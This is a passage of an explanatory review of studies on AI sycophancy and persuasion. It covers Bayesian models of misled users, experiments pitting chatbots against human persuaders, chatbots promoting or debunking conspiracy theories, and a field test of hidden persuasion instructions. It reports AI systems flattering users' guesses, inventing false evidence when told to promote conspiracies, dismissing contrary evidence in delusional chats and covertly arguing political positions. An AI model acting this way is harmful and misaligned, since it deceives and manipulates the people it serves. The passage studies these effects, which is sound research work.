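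Knowing how the chatbot selects its facts protects the user here. If she knows that it picks from two facts to persuade her of the claim, she reasons that it would find a supporting fact 84% of the time if the claim were true and 64% of the time if it were false. A supporting fact then multiplies her odds by only 1.31. An opposing fact multiplies them by 0.44, because the chatbot would mention one only if neither fact supported the claim. When the claim is false, the average multiplier is 0.64 × 1.31 + 0.36 × 0.44 = 1, so the limit applies again. If she knows that the chatbot picks from ten facts, a supporting one raises her odds by less than 1%.

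### Evidence made to fit a guess

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) treats sycophancy as biased sampling. In its model, a user trying to discover a pattern has several hypotheses and tells a chatbot one of them. An unbiased chatbot would reply with examples drawn from the world, and given enough of these, a Bayesian user would settle on the hypothesis that best fits reality. A sycophantic chatbot instead draws its examples from what the world would look like if the user's hypothesis were right, and the user mistakes them for independent evidence.

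Batista and Griffiths prove that examples drawn from a user's own hypothesis bring users as a group no closer to the truth. Suppose a user names each hypothesis with the probability she gives it, and the chatbot then produces each example with the probability that the named hypothesis gives it. Over many users, examples turn up exactly as often as the users expect, so the average belief after the reply equals the average belief before it. Each individual, however, keeps receiving examples that fit her hypothesis and becomes more and more convinced of it.

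Under these conditions the examples look just like honest evidence, so she could detect a problem only by noticing that they depend on what she says. An informed user in the simulations of Chandra and colleagues detects a fabricator in the same way.

The two accounts of sycophancy differ in how strongly the chatbot steers the user. In the vaccine model, a user who starts out 69% confident in the falsehood ends up certain of it 69% of the time if the chatbot draws its reports from what she would expect under the view she voices. If it always gives the most supportive report, this happens about 90% of the time. Sampling only turns existing leanings into certainties, while always choosing the most supportive report also adds believers to whichever side was ahead.

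Batista and Griffiths tested their account on 557 people recruited online, using a version of the psychologist Peter Wason's 1960 puzzle. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to discover the rule behind them, which was that all three must be even. In each of three rounds they saw a sequence, stated a guess and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. The later sequences came from a chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, whose instructions varied from group to group. If a participant guessed "increases by 2", a confirming chatbot might offer 8, 10, 12, which fits both the guess and the true rule. A disconfirming one might offer 2, 8, 14, which fits the true rule but not the guess.

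| Sequences from the chatbot | Found the rule | Change in confidence, first to third round |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| Chosen to contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| Chosen to fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| No instructions on what to choose | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

The researchers told a fifth chatbot to praise participants, and 11.8% of that group found the rule. The chatbot without special instructions and the one instructed to confirm guesses gave statistically equivalent results. Random sequences led to five times as many discoveries, and the large drop in confidence suggests that many people who failed at least noticed they were wrong.

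The evidence for the effect on confidence is stronger than the evidence for the ranking of discovery rates. The difference in discoveries between confirming and contradicting sequences could be due to chance. Dropouts may also have inflated the discovery rate for random sequences, since 16.1% of that group gave no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% of the group with confirming sequences. But even if 16.1% also gave no final guess and all of them would have guessed wrong, about a quarter of the random-sequence group would still have succeeded.

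The puzzle also suits the theory unusually well, because a typical first guess is a special case of the true rule, so examples that fit the guess can never refute it. Batista and Griffiths point out that the stakes were low and that people may hold political or social beliefs more firmly. Still, the experiment shows that an ordinary chatbot, without any instruction to flatter, can leave people surer of a wrong answer in about five minutes.

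It is less clear why an ordinary chatbot behaves this way. Batista and Griffiths suggest that it may take a request for help as a request for confirmation, or that training on human ratings has rewarded agreement. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) found that models defer to users even when doing so cannot win approval, and that they also revise their answers in response to claims from other sources. Their explanation is that the model treats the user's assertion as evidence and gives it too much weight. If so, when the chatbot and the user repeat each other's claims, both mistake the repetition for independent information.

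### Are real users naive?

In the largest experiment on this question, talking to a sycophantic chatbot brought the decisions of people who leaned in opposite directions closer together. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave about 1,500 Americans ten tasks each from a set of 30, including investing, estimating taxes and sharing money with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then either decided at once or talked to the chatbot for up to four minutes before deciding. Of the considerations the chatbot raised, 62% favoured the participant's leaning. The gap between the decisions of participants with opposite leanings shrank by 0.22 standard deviations, whereas it should have widened if people took those considerations at face value. Of 249 researchers who predicted the result, 82% had expected the gap to widen.

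Conlon and Schwardmann also instructed a chatbot to be more sycophantic, which raised the share of supporting considerations to 77%. The gap was then about the same as without a chat, so the added sycophancy influenced people only enough to cancel the benefit of the advice. None of the 102 other language models they tested was as sycophantic, and they found no upward trend in sycophancy since 2024.

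Their explanation resembles the informed user. In their model, the chatbot has some information about the best decision but shades its advice by an amount β toward the user's leaning. The user expects an amount b and subtracts it. If G is the initial gap between two users who lean in opposite directions, and w is the weight they give the advice, then

change in the gap = w × [2(β − b) − G].

If b equals β, the shading disappears and both users move toward the same information. The gap between them widens only if the chatbot's shading exceeds what they expect by more than half the initial gap. In the experiment, people who used AI at least weekly converged more than those who used it less, which fits the idea that experience teaches users to make this correction. But how often people used AI was not randomly assigned, so frequent users may also differ in other ways.

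The results conflict with the simulations less than they seem to. The average conversation had about nine messages, half of them from the chatbot, which is too few for even a naive user in the vaccine model to reach 99%. An average can also improve while a few people go badly wrong. In that model, most users of a mildly sycophantic chatbot learn the truth, and the researchers are concerned with the minority who don't. The chatbot in the decision tasks was also useful, improving accuracy on questions with a right answer, whereas the number puzzle required examples that could prove a guess wrong, which a confirming chatbot doesn't supply. Conlon and Schwardmann leave open whether sycophancy does more harm on matters tied to people's identities.

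### Other sources, and leaving

Simulated users see no outside information and stay for all 100 rounds, whereas real people can consult other sources and leave early. In the model, one honest fact from elsewhere moves a naive user 0.2 steps toward the truth on average, since it favours the truth with probability 0.6 and the falsehood with probability 0.4. A chatbot that picks between two facts moves her 0.28 steps toward the falsehood, so reading three honest facts for every two of its messages more than cancels its effect. Against a fabricator with a target, she needs five honest facts per message to break even. Checking other sources therefore works well against weak selection, but few people would do it often enough to offset a fabricator.

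Checking a second source works less well if the user's own searches are slanted. Batista and Griffiths cite Leung and Urminsky's finding that people often search with terms that reflect what they already suspect, such as "caffeine health risks" rather than "caffeine health effects", and don't correct for this. The second source then repeats the bias of the first.

Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, suggest that outside evidence may also have to exceed a certain strength. They write H for the logarithm of the odds on the falsehood. If the user has no initial tilt toward either side, H changes over time at the rate

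aH − 2r sinh H,

where a combines how strongly the chatbot echoes her with how much she enjoys flattery, and r is the strength of her own tendency to return to doubt. (The function sinh H is close to H when H is small and grows very fast when H is large.) If a is at most 2r, she always drifts back to 50%. Above that threshold, 50% becomes unstable and she settles on one side or the other. Genuine evidence adds a steady pull toward the truth, which can dislodge a false belief if it is strong enough. Selected facts are harder to counter, because they always point the way she already leans and so act like extra flattery.

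Near the threshold, Ghosh and colleagues' equation predicts milder convictions than the unshakeable ones they describe. When r is 0.5, the threshold is a = 1. The user ends up about 90% confident at a = 2, and reaching 99% takes an a of nearly 11. The researchers haven't fitted the model to any data, so nobody knows where real users would fall. They propose a test that anyone can run, which is to start several separate conversations from slightly different leanings and see whether the chatbot's evidence supports different sides.

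Leaving early limits the damage but doesn't prevent it. A naive user who leaves a fabricator after five messages has already gone from 50% to 88% confidence, and she may come back. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the chats of 19 people whose conversations showed signs of delusion and who, or whose families, had reported harm. The median conversation had only 14 messages. The chatbot would have written about seven of them, fewer than the twelve needed to move a user from even odds to 99%. But the logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, an average of about 250 conversations per person. If a user starts each conversation with the beliefs she held at the end of the last, the chatbot's influence builds up much as it would in one long conversation.

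In these logs the chatbot also sometimes dismissed evidence against the user's beliefs, which weakens the protection outside sources offer. When either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation tended to be more than twice as long. This is only a correlation, and the most attached users may simply have talked longest. Moore and colleagues studied only people who had come to harm, so their logs can't be used to estimate how many users leave before that happens.

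## How far does a single conversation move people?

In the vaccine model, a fabricating chatbot needs twelve messages to move a naive user from even odds to near-certainty. Persuaders in real experiments often get about six messages, and on average they change people's views far less. In the British experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, which compared AI with skilled human persuaders, the average shift was about 14 points out of 100.

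### AI against four kinds of human persuader

Participants were randomly paired with an AI, a human or, in the control group, a non-political chatbot, and were not told which kind of partner they had. They discussed one of ten policy stances for up to ten exchanges, with a median of six. The AI persuaders, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, were instructed to persuade by supplying information.

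The researchers sought out strong human opponents. Before the first study, they ran a four-round tournament among 1,154 online workers and invited roughly the best tenth to take part, along with 132 ordinary workers as a baseline. They also recruited 56 elite debaters, all of whom had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the ten stances by vote, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For a later study, the researchers hired 19 professional canvassers from a fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations.

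| Human persuaders | Their effect, compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 tournament winners | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

The two columns add up to the AI's own effect, which is about 13 points in this pooled analysis, slightly below the 13.9 points in the first two studies. In those two studies, the AI outperformed the human debaters on all ten issues, by 3.0 to 9.6 points, and the highest estimate for any individual human was 9.9 points. The debaters picked stances they expected to argue well, so the shifts might be smaller on other issues. The choice of stances can't explain the AI's lead, because everyone argued for the same ones.

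Among people who opposed their assigned stance at the start, 48% supported it after talking with an AI, compared with 24% to 34% across the classes of human persuaders. Some of them would have drifted across the midpoint without any persuasion, so the AI didn't cause all of these changes. Its 16.5-point lead over the human persuaders is a safer figure, since drift affects both groups.

Moving a slider on a questionnaire costs participants no money, and earlier work had found that an AI's effects on attitudes and behaviour can be unrelated, so Hackenburg and colleagues ran a fourth study with real money. Participants talked with Claude Opus 4.6, one of 18 canvassers or a control chatbot, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had spent seven years raising money for that charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average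 gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. The share of people who gave something was 6 percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers, and the AI's donors gave 12.9 pence more on average.

A pound is a small stake, and people might do better in person than by text. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that the AI only changes how people answer questionnaires.

### More claims, accurate or not

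Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI wins because it gives more information. They used an automated system to pick out every checkable factual claim in a conversation and look it up on the web. The AI made about 37 such claims per conversation, while the elite debaters made about three.

The researchers then compared 13 groups of conversations, each with a different kind of persuader or AI model. Differences in the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation between the groups' average persuasive effects (R² = 0.89). The fit is this close partly because averaging over hundreds of conversations removes most of the differences between individuals, so it doesn't show how accurately anyone could predict a particular person's response.

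The fit uses the logarithm of the number of claims, so each doubling of claims adds the same number of points. The AI made about twelve times as many claims as the debaters but moved people less than twice as far. Based on those two groups alone, each doubling adds between 1.3 and 1.7 points. If that rate continued, the AI would need thousands of claims per conversation to add another 10 points, and few people would read that many.

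It is less clear why claims matter. The researchers didn't randomly assign how many claims each persuader made, but the AI became both less informative and less persuasive when limited to human message lengths and typing speeds. Each claim may persuade a little, or a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that appeals to a particular reader. People may also take many facts as a sign of a strong case without weighing any of them.

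Accuracy seems to contribute little to persuasion. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with it, and the number of accurate claims alone was a worse predictor than the total (an R² of 0.75). Participants rarely noticed when claims were inaccurate. The correlation between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and the participant's sense that the persuader had "lied or made things up" was only 0.05.

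### What makes a model more persuasive

The emphasis on information came from an earlier and much larger project. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with almost 77,000 people in Britain. It compared four ways of making a model more persuasive: extra training in persuasion (post-training), better instructions, a larger model and arguments tailored to the individual.

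Post-training raised persuasiveness by as much as 51%, and instructions raised it by as much as 27%. These gains are relative, so a 51% gain would turn a 10-point shift into one of about 15 points. Model size and personalisation had smaller effects.

The small gain from personalisation is surprising because much of the worry about AI persuasion concerns messages built around a person's own data. But a chatbot can also adapt to what someone says during the conversation, without a profile. In the same experiments, conversation was significantly more persuasive than one-way messages, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Oxford researchers reveal how conversational AI can change political opinions*. This might be because the chatbot can answer objections, or just because people pay more attention when they have to reply.

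Hackenburg points out in the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) that developers can train very small, widely available models to be as persuasive as the biggest commercial ones. A campaign could therefore build its own persuasive chatbot even if the largest models were guarded against such use.

Across 466,769 fact-checked claims, the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. This may be because a model pushed to produce more claims runs out of good ones. It is less likely that falsehoods persuade better than facts, given the 2026 finding that accurate and inaccurate claims work about equally well.

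### Voters with a candidate already

People may be easier to persuade about a policy they have hardly thought about than about a candidate they support. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters* notes that research on political advertising had often found voters hard to persuade in high-stakes campaigns. Lin and colleagues therefore tested chatbots on elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. Their study appeared in *Nature* in 2025, the same week that *Science* published the British project. Stafford's *Language models are persuasive* compares the two.

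*AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that chatbots in two projects shifted opposition voters' preferences by 10 percentage points or more in many cases, and could do so in either direction. Opposition voters have the most room to move toward a candidate, so a 10-point shift among them would be a smaller shift in the whole electorate. Even so, people already committed to a candidate can evidently be swayed.

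### Does it matter which way the chatbot pushes?

If people could recognise good arguments, a chatbot would talk them out of a falsehood more easily than into one. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this on 3,996 Americans in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. A chatbot then argued for or against the theory, and the participant rated their belief again. An automated fact-check classed 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true.

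In three of their four experiments, the researchers allowed the models to lie.

| Model | Change in belief when told to promote the theory | Change when told to debunk it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| GPT-4o as released | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

The truth had no consistent advantage. GPT-4o was about equally persuasive when arguing toward the truth and away from it, and the newer models differed in which they did better. The experiments had no control group, but in earlier work with the same method, people who chatted about something unrelated hardly changed their beliefs.

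The one exception was GPT-5.2, which mostly ignored the instruction to promote conspiracy theories and argued against them instead. Belief fell by 14 points in the group it was supposed to convince. This result reflects the model's training more than people's resistance to falsehoods. So does the finding that GPT-4o's power to promote conspiracies fell by about two-thirds when it was told to use only accurate arguments.

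The newer models that invented more evidence were not more convincing. When the models promoted conspiracies, 41% of Claude's claims were false, compared with 82% of Grok's and 89% of Gemini's, yet Claude raised belief the most and Gemini the least. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, and Gemini also refused more often than the other two. But the comparison fits the British finding that a claim's accuracy has little to do with how well it persuades.

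In the first experiment, participants also rated the misleading chatbot's arguments as stronger than the debunking chatbot's, found it more collaborative and said it gave them more new information. Their trust in AI rose after both kinds of conversation, but more after the misleading one. Costello and colleagues suggest that because participants had chosen theories they half believed, the debunking chatbot had to challenge their judgement, while the misleading one affirmed it.

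The new beliefs weren't hard to undo. At the end of the first experiment, the researchers told participants in the promotion group that the AI had misled them, and its false claims were rebutted in a second conversation. Belief fell by 19.2 points, ending 5.8 points below its starting level. This correction was immediate and came from the people who had arranged the deception, which most misled people can't expect.

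Debunking changed what people would say in public much more than promotion did. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and rated how likely they were to share it. After debunking, the share willing to post in favour of the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share willing to post against it rose by 22.2. After promotion, willingness to post in favour rose by less than 9 points with every model, and none of the increases was statistically significant. A chatbot may persuade someone privately without turning them into an advocate, perhaps because people are more careful when their reputation is at stake.

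The AI Trials Observatory, a regularly updated review by Tappin, Hewitt and Hackenburg, found in November 2026 that debunking conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations across nine trials. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) cite the figure in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*.

Costello and colleagues' first experiment seems far above that average, with a reduction of 1.06 standard deviations. But they recruited people who were unsure, so the starting ratings had a standard deviation of only about 11 points. In a more varied sample, with a standard deviation of 27 points, the same 12-point drop would be 0.45 standard deviations. The choice of participants could therefore explain the entire gap between the two figures.

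Political opinions can also be easier to move in one direction than the other. Velez and colleagues had a chatbot argue against people's views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. One conversation moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations on average, but supporters moved by 0.42 and opponents by only 0.22. With the same chatbot and method, a campaign against the policy would have looked almost twice as effective as one in favour.

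How far a conversation with AI moved people also depended on the participants and set-up, even on a single issue. In a separate test on the same topic with paid online participants, Claude Sonnet 5 moved opinions by 0.82 standard deviations and DeepSeek V3.2 by 0.56.

### When opinions barely moved

In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, 266 Americans each considered one of 50 contested topics, such as whether schools should encourage parents to track their children by GPS. One group argued for at least ten minutes with GPT-4o, which took the opposite side. Another did the same with a version that was given their age, occupation, personality and general opinions. A third group read a statement against their view and could search the web.

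The researchers measured how far each person's answer moved in either direction on a five-point scale. The average change was 0.87 points with the ordinary chatbot, 0.93 with the personalised one and 0.75 for those who only read the statement. The chatbots' answers moved further, by 1.19 points for the ordinary one and 1.48 for the personalised one, mostly toward the user's.

This is weaker evidence that people resist than it looks, because the experiment differs from the others in ways that would hide an effect. The comparison group read an opposing argument, so the small differences show only what a debate adds to reading. Counting movement in either direction also mixes persuasion with backlash and careless answers. And with about 83 people in each group, chance could be hiding a sizeable effect. Based on the spread of the answers, the difference between the ordinary chatbot and the statement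 has a margin of error of about 0.34 points, so the true difference could be anything from −0.22 to 0.46 points. The upper end is close to the 0.49 points by which Velez and colleagues' chatbot moved people on their own five-point scale.

The most interesting explanation for the weak result is that the chatbot shifted toward the user's view during the conversation, whereas the averaging models assume that a persuader's message stays constant. In most conversations where the two sides ended up closer together, the chatbot had moved more than the user. The instructions that Hackenburg and colleagues gave their models may have prevented this. If so, the weak result applies to typical agreeable chatbots and the strong ones to chatbots instructed to persuade.

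### What an average shift hides

If the woman who rates the cycle lane at 30 talked with one of these persuasive chatbots, an average shift of 14 points would take her to 44. She would still be slightly opposed and well short of the sponsor's target of 80. But the average is a poor predictor of how far she would move.

Costello and colleagues' results show how much people vary. The standard deviation of individual changes can be worked out from the margin of error on the average:

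standard deviation ≈ margin of error × √(number of people) / 1.96.

In the first experiment, the margin of error was about 1.45 points for promotion and 2 points for debunking. With about 546 people in each group, these margins imply standard deviations of about 17 and 24 points. Both are larger than the average changes of 13.6 and 12.1 points, so many people must have hardly moved, or moved the wrong way, while others moved much further than average. Part of this spread comes from people giving slightly different answers when asked twice.

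How far a conversation moves someone is partly predictable. Pooling all four experiments, the researchers estimated that promotion and debunking would leave beliefs 17.5 points apart among the least movable quarter of participants and 39.1 points apart among the most movable quarter. People who trusted AI moved more in both directions, while frequent users of AI moved less. Political views, age and religiosity made no reliable difference.

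The limits of the rating scale also distort averages. Someone who already rates a stance at 95 out of 100 can rise by only 5 points, however good the arguments are. In the British experiments, the AI shifted views more than humans did, by 8.7 points among people who started relatively opposed (at the 25th percentile) and 3.7 points among those who started relatively favourable (at the 75th). Hackenburg and colleagues note that having less room to rise on the scale may explain part of this difference.

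Limited room on the scale also affects a hopeful finding about conspiracy theories. In the first experiment, debunking lowered belief by 40 points or more in 16% of people, while promotion raised it that much in only 7%. Costello and colleagues suggest that the truth may have an advantage in producing large changes of mind. But the average starting belief was 55, and nobody who starts above 60 can rise by 40 points. If the starting ratings followed a bell curve, about a third of participants started too high to rise that far, and only about a tenth started too low to fall that far. Among those with enough room, the shares would be roughly 18% for debunking and 10% for promotion, so debunking would still have an advantage, though a smaller one.

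A modest average shift in opinion can matter a great deal in a yes-or-no decision. In the basic income experiment, an average movement of 0.49 points on a five-point scale corresponded to a shift of 21 percentage points in a hypothetical vote, because many people only had to move between neutral and support. A sponsor who needs votes can therefore ignore people who are far from switching sides.

Shifting someone's belief to a chosen level is much harder than shifting it at all. One participant in the conspiracy experiments was 49% confident that the government uses aircraft trails to control people's behaviour. In a single sitting, their confidence rose to 99% after GPT-4o argued for the theory with invented evidence, then fell to 10% after the correction. But GPT-4o had been told only to argue for the theory, not to produce a particular rating, and it would have followed the same instruction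 with the participants whose confidence barely changed.

To test control in the stricter sense, researchers would have to give the chatbot a target rating, such as 70, and measure how far from it each person ended up. The spread in the conspiracy experiment suggests how large the misses might be. Suppose a chatbot treated everyone alike but produced exactly the right average change, and individual changes followed a bell curve. About 23% of people would end up within 5 points of the target if the standard deviation were 17 points, and about 17% if it were 24. A chatbot that asked for a new rating every few messages and adjusted its arguments could probably do better, though people might start to wonder why it kept asking.

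## Do the shifts last, and do they occur in ordinary use?

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked the people from their persuasion experiments to rate the same policies again, and most of the change had disappeared. Among those who answered, the AI's average effect was 12.9 points out of 100 straight after the conversation and 1.9 points ten months later.

### Ten months after one conversation

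The follow-up reached 2,782 of the roughly 4,000 people who had discussed policies, five to ten months after their conversations (median ten). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to tell apart from zero. The AI's remaining effect is also uncertain, with an error range of 0.4 to 3.3 points, but it was still 1.5 points larger than the humans'. The researchers hadn't registered this analysis in advance. People who had talked with an AI were as likely to return as those who had talked with a human, so selective dropout probably doesn't explain the difference.

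Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI kept 14% of its effect and the humans 5%. They had some reason to expect the AI's effect to fade faster, because its long, rapid messages give readers little time to think of objections, and opinions that people change without much thought tend not to last. They also argue that an effect that lasts for months is hard to explain as participants telling the researchers what they wanted to hear.

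A single later measurement doesn't show how the effect changed in the meantime. If it shrank at a steady rate, it halved every three to four months and will soon be gone. It may instead have dropped within weeks and then levelled off, in which case the remaining 1.9 points could last.

In the charity experiment, the researchers gave participants a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later and asked again how much they wanted to donate. By then, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on donations, though the charity kept the money from the first round.

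### Follow-ups after weeks

Earlier follow-ups of AI conversations had stopped at one or two months. In a pilot for their field experiment, Velez and colleagues looked more closely at how the shifts in belief faded. In July 2026 they randomly gave 4,423 users of a chatbot one of two versions. One had hidden instructions to argue that social media is good for mental health, and the other had instructions to give a balanced account. The researchers paid users to discuss social media with the chatbot, then removed the instructions and kept asking users for their views.

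While the instructions were in place, the one-sided chatbot moved views by 0.17 standard deviations relative to the balanced one. Three weeks later the difference was 0.10, over the next several weeks it was between 0.06 and 0.08, and nine weeks after the instructions were removed it was 0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero. The longest-lasting shift was in whether people believed that scientists consider social media harmful. Those who had used the one-sided version remained less convinced of this, by about 0.1 standard deviations, for eight weeks. The survey had five questions, so the shift on this one may have lasted longest by chance.

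The effects of debunking seem to last longer. In a 2024 experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, conversations with GPT-4 cut belief in conspiracy theories by 20%, and the reduction persisted two months later (cited in Linch 2026, *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an analysis for the research organisation Forethought). Perhaps a belief is less likely to return if a person has heard specific facts against it and reads nothing afterwards that contradicts those facts. But someone whose opinion on a policy has shifted may soon read a newspaper column that argues the other way.

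### Moral judgements that didn't drift back

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports a small experiment in which the shifts did not fade. Participants were 53 people recruited at the University of Hong Kong, who rated eight minor wrongs, such as a manager promoting a relative who does poor work, from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). After four of the ratings, they spent five minutes discussing the case with a chatbot, which argued for leniency if their rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. After the other four, they chatted about harmless subjects, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs.

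When the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0 and was 6.8 two weeks later. When it argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then to 4.7. Ratings hardly changed after the harmless chats.

These numbers are hard to interpret because of the study's design. The first rating decided which way the chatbot pushed, so it always pushed toward the middle of the scale, and unusually high or low answers tend to drift that way anyway when people answer again. The average change in the harmless chats doesn't control for this, because falls in high ratings and rises in low ones cancel out. A fair comparison would also split the ratings from the harmless chats at 5. Teng and colleagues report that a supplementary analysis ruled out this drift.

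They also say that the effect strengthened over the two weeks, but the difference between the ratings straight after the chat and those at follow-up wasn't statistically significant. Drift could also look like growth, because people remember a rating they gave five minutes earlier and stay close to it, but judge afresh after two weeks. Two weeks is also too soon to tell whether a change will last. In the social-media pilot, the shift had partly faded after three weeks, though more than half remained, so even a real effect on moral judgements might have faded by the following summer.

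### Eight weeks with a chatbot that argues in passing

All of these people discussed a subject that researchers had chosen. Most users choose their own subjects, so a sponsor who wants to influence them has to fit its message into conversations about other things. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok did this clumsily, inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Velez and colleagues built a subtler chatbot, which waits for a suitable moment, to find out how much it could influence users.

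The researchers emailed almost five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled on the study's own chatbot platform. The platform could search the web, write code, generate images and hold spoken conversations. It ran on DeepSeek V3.2 or, if the user preferred, Claude Sonnet 5. Participants who already used another chatbot could bring over a document describing their preferences. They had four weeks to get used to the platform, and their trust in it rose slightly during that time.

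In August 2026 the researchers randomly divided 3,160 active users into three groups. For the next eight weeks, 1,422 of them had a chatbot with a hidden instruction to argue against their view of universal basic income. Another 1,106 had the ordinary chatbot. The remaining 632 also had the ordinary chatbot, and at the end they held one openly persuasive conversation about basic income as part of a survey. Everybody received $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations.

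Velez and colleagues chose basic income because they thought opinions on it would be easy to influence. Few Americans have firm views on it, it appeals to people in both parties, and it can come up naturally when someone mentions jobs, money or automation. AI companies also have a plausible interest in it, as a response to the unemployment their products may cause. The chatbot's hidden instruction was to add one or two sentences on the subject, at most once per conversation and only if the conversation led there.

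Even so, the chatbot rarely had occasion to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations during the experiment, compared with 23% to 30% when the researchers tested the instruction on messages from the first four weeks. Those earlier messages may have been unusually suitable, because the researchers had paid people in those weeks to do tasks such as looking up economic data. After five weeks, only a third of the group had come across basic income. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page, which brought the share to 60% by the end. They estimate that reaching 60% without these additions would have taken another 11 weeks.

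The stealth chatbot moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations toward the side it argued for, or 0.05 points on a five-point scale. This barely passed the researchers' preregistered one-sided test, with a margin of error from zero to 0.069. In a hypothetical vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, the chatbot's side gained 1 percentage point, which could easily be chance. Weekly surveys showed no detectable effect at any stage and no sign that one was building. The single overt conversation shifted opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much as the stealth chatbot did.

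### Why one conversation did more than eight weeks

The argument's limited reach doesn't fully explain the small effect. The hidden instruction raised the share of participants who met an argument for the assigned side at least once by 51 percentage points. Dividing the average effect by that increase gives an estimated effect of 0.068 on the people the argument reached, assuming the instruction affected no one else. Reaching every user would therefore have roughly doubled the effect, but still left it at less than a fifth of that of one overt conversation.

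Most of the gap must come from something else, and the obvious explanation is that passing remarks persuade weakly. In a typical stealth conversation that raised basic income, the sentences naming it totalled 54 words, compared with 212 in a typical overt conversation. Arguments against basic income often began by granting its benefits. The social-media pilot supports this explanation. Its instructions were also hidden, but the researchers had paid people to discuss the subject, and the chatbot shifted their views by 0.17 standard deviations even though the comparison group heard a balanced account.

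Some of the gap may also be due to the effect fading over time. The survey measured the overt conversation's effect immediately, whereas a stealth argument might have been made weeks earlier. Velez and colleagues therefore looked separately at people who had recently had a conversation in which basic income could have come up.

| Who received what | Shift in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Stealth chatbot, everyone assigned to it | 0.034 |
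| Stealth chatbot, people its arguments reached | 0.068 |
| The same, with an opening in the last seven days | 0.087 |
| The same, with an opening in the last 24 hours | 0.14 |
| One overt conversation | 0.36 |

The shifts seem to fade, but the evidence is weak. People who talk about money the day before a survey may differ from those who don't, and the researchers warn against reading these estimates as causal. An opening also led to a mention of basic income in only about 11% of conversations, so most of those who had talked about money probably hadn't just read an argument about it.

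If passing remarks change opinions, more of them should change opinions more. To test this, the researchers used each person's earlier conversations to predict how many openings for such remarks they would offer. The top third went on to have 1.87 persuasive conversations on average and the bottom third 0.78, but the top third's opinions moved no further. This shows that extra remarks had no large effect, but it doesn't rule out a small one. If every persuasive conversation had added the same amount, the top third would have moved only about 0.03 standard deviations further than the bottom third, and the experiment was too small to detect that difference.

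The researchers had planned another survey four weeks later to measure how long both effects lasted, but they cancelled it because the stealth effect was so small. As a result, nobody knows how much of the overt conversation's 0.36 effect lasted.

### What users noticed

Although the stealth chatbot was gentle, its users rated it 0.13 standard deviations higher for trying to persuade them, and 0.12 higher for feeling biased, than users of the ordinary chatbot rated theirs. The stealth chatbot's users were also 0.11 standard deviations less willing to recommend it to a friend or keep using it. These differences are small, but each is about three times the change in opinion that the chatbot produced.

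Trust in the platform didn't fall, and neither did the number of messages people sent. But the researchers paid participants to hold ten conversations a week, so they may have put up with a chatbot they would otherwise have abandoned. On the other hand, the consent form mentioned that they might encounter persuasive information, which could have made them more watchful than ordinary users.

Open persuasion is much easier to spot than stealth persuasion. When participants rated how much the chatbot was trying to persuade them, the overt chatbot scored 1.55 standard deviations higher than one that talked about autumn. Velez and colleagues also took real opening messages from the stealth group, generated replies to them under the overt instructions, and scored both versions with a model trained to predict users' preferences. The stealth reply scored higher in 67% of pairs. A sponsor who wants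 the bigger effect of open persuasion therefore has to accept replies that users will probably enjoy less and more easily recognise as persuasion.

The Hong Kong experiment seems to conflict with this, since its participants found the moralising chatbot as likeable and convincing as the harmless one. Teng and colleagues conclude that people were unaware of its influence. But the researchers didn't ask participants whether the chatbot had been trying to change anyone's mind, and people can like a chatbot while recognising that it is trying to persuade them.

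### What the field experiment may over- or understate

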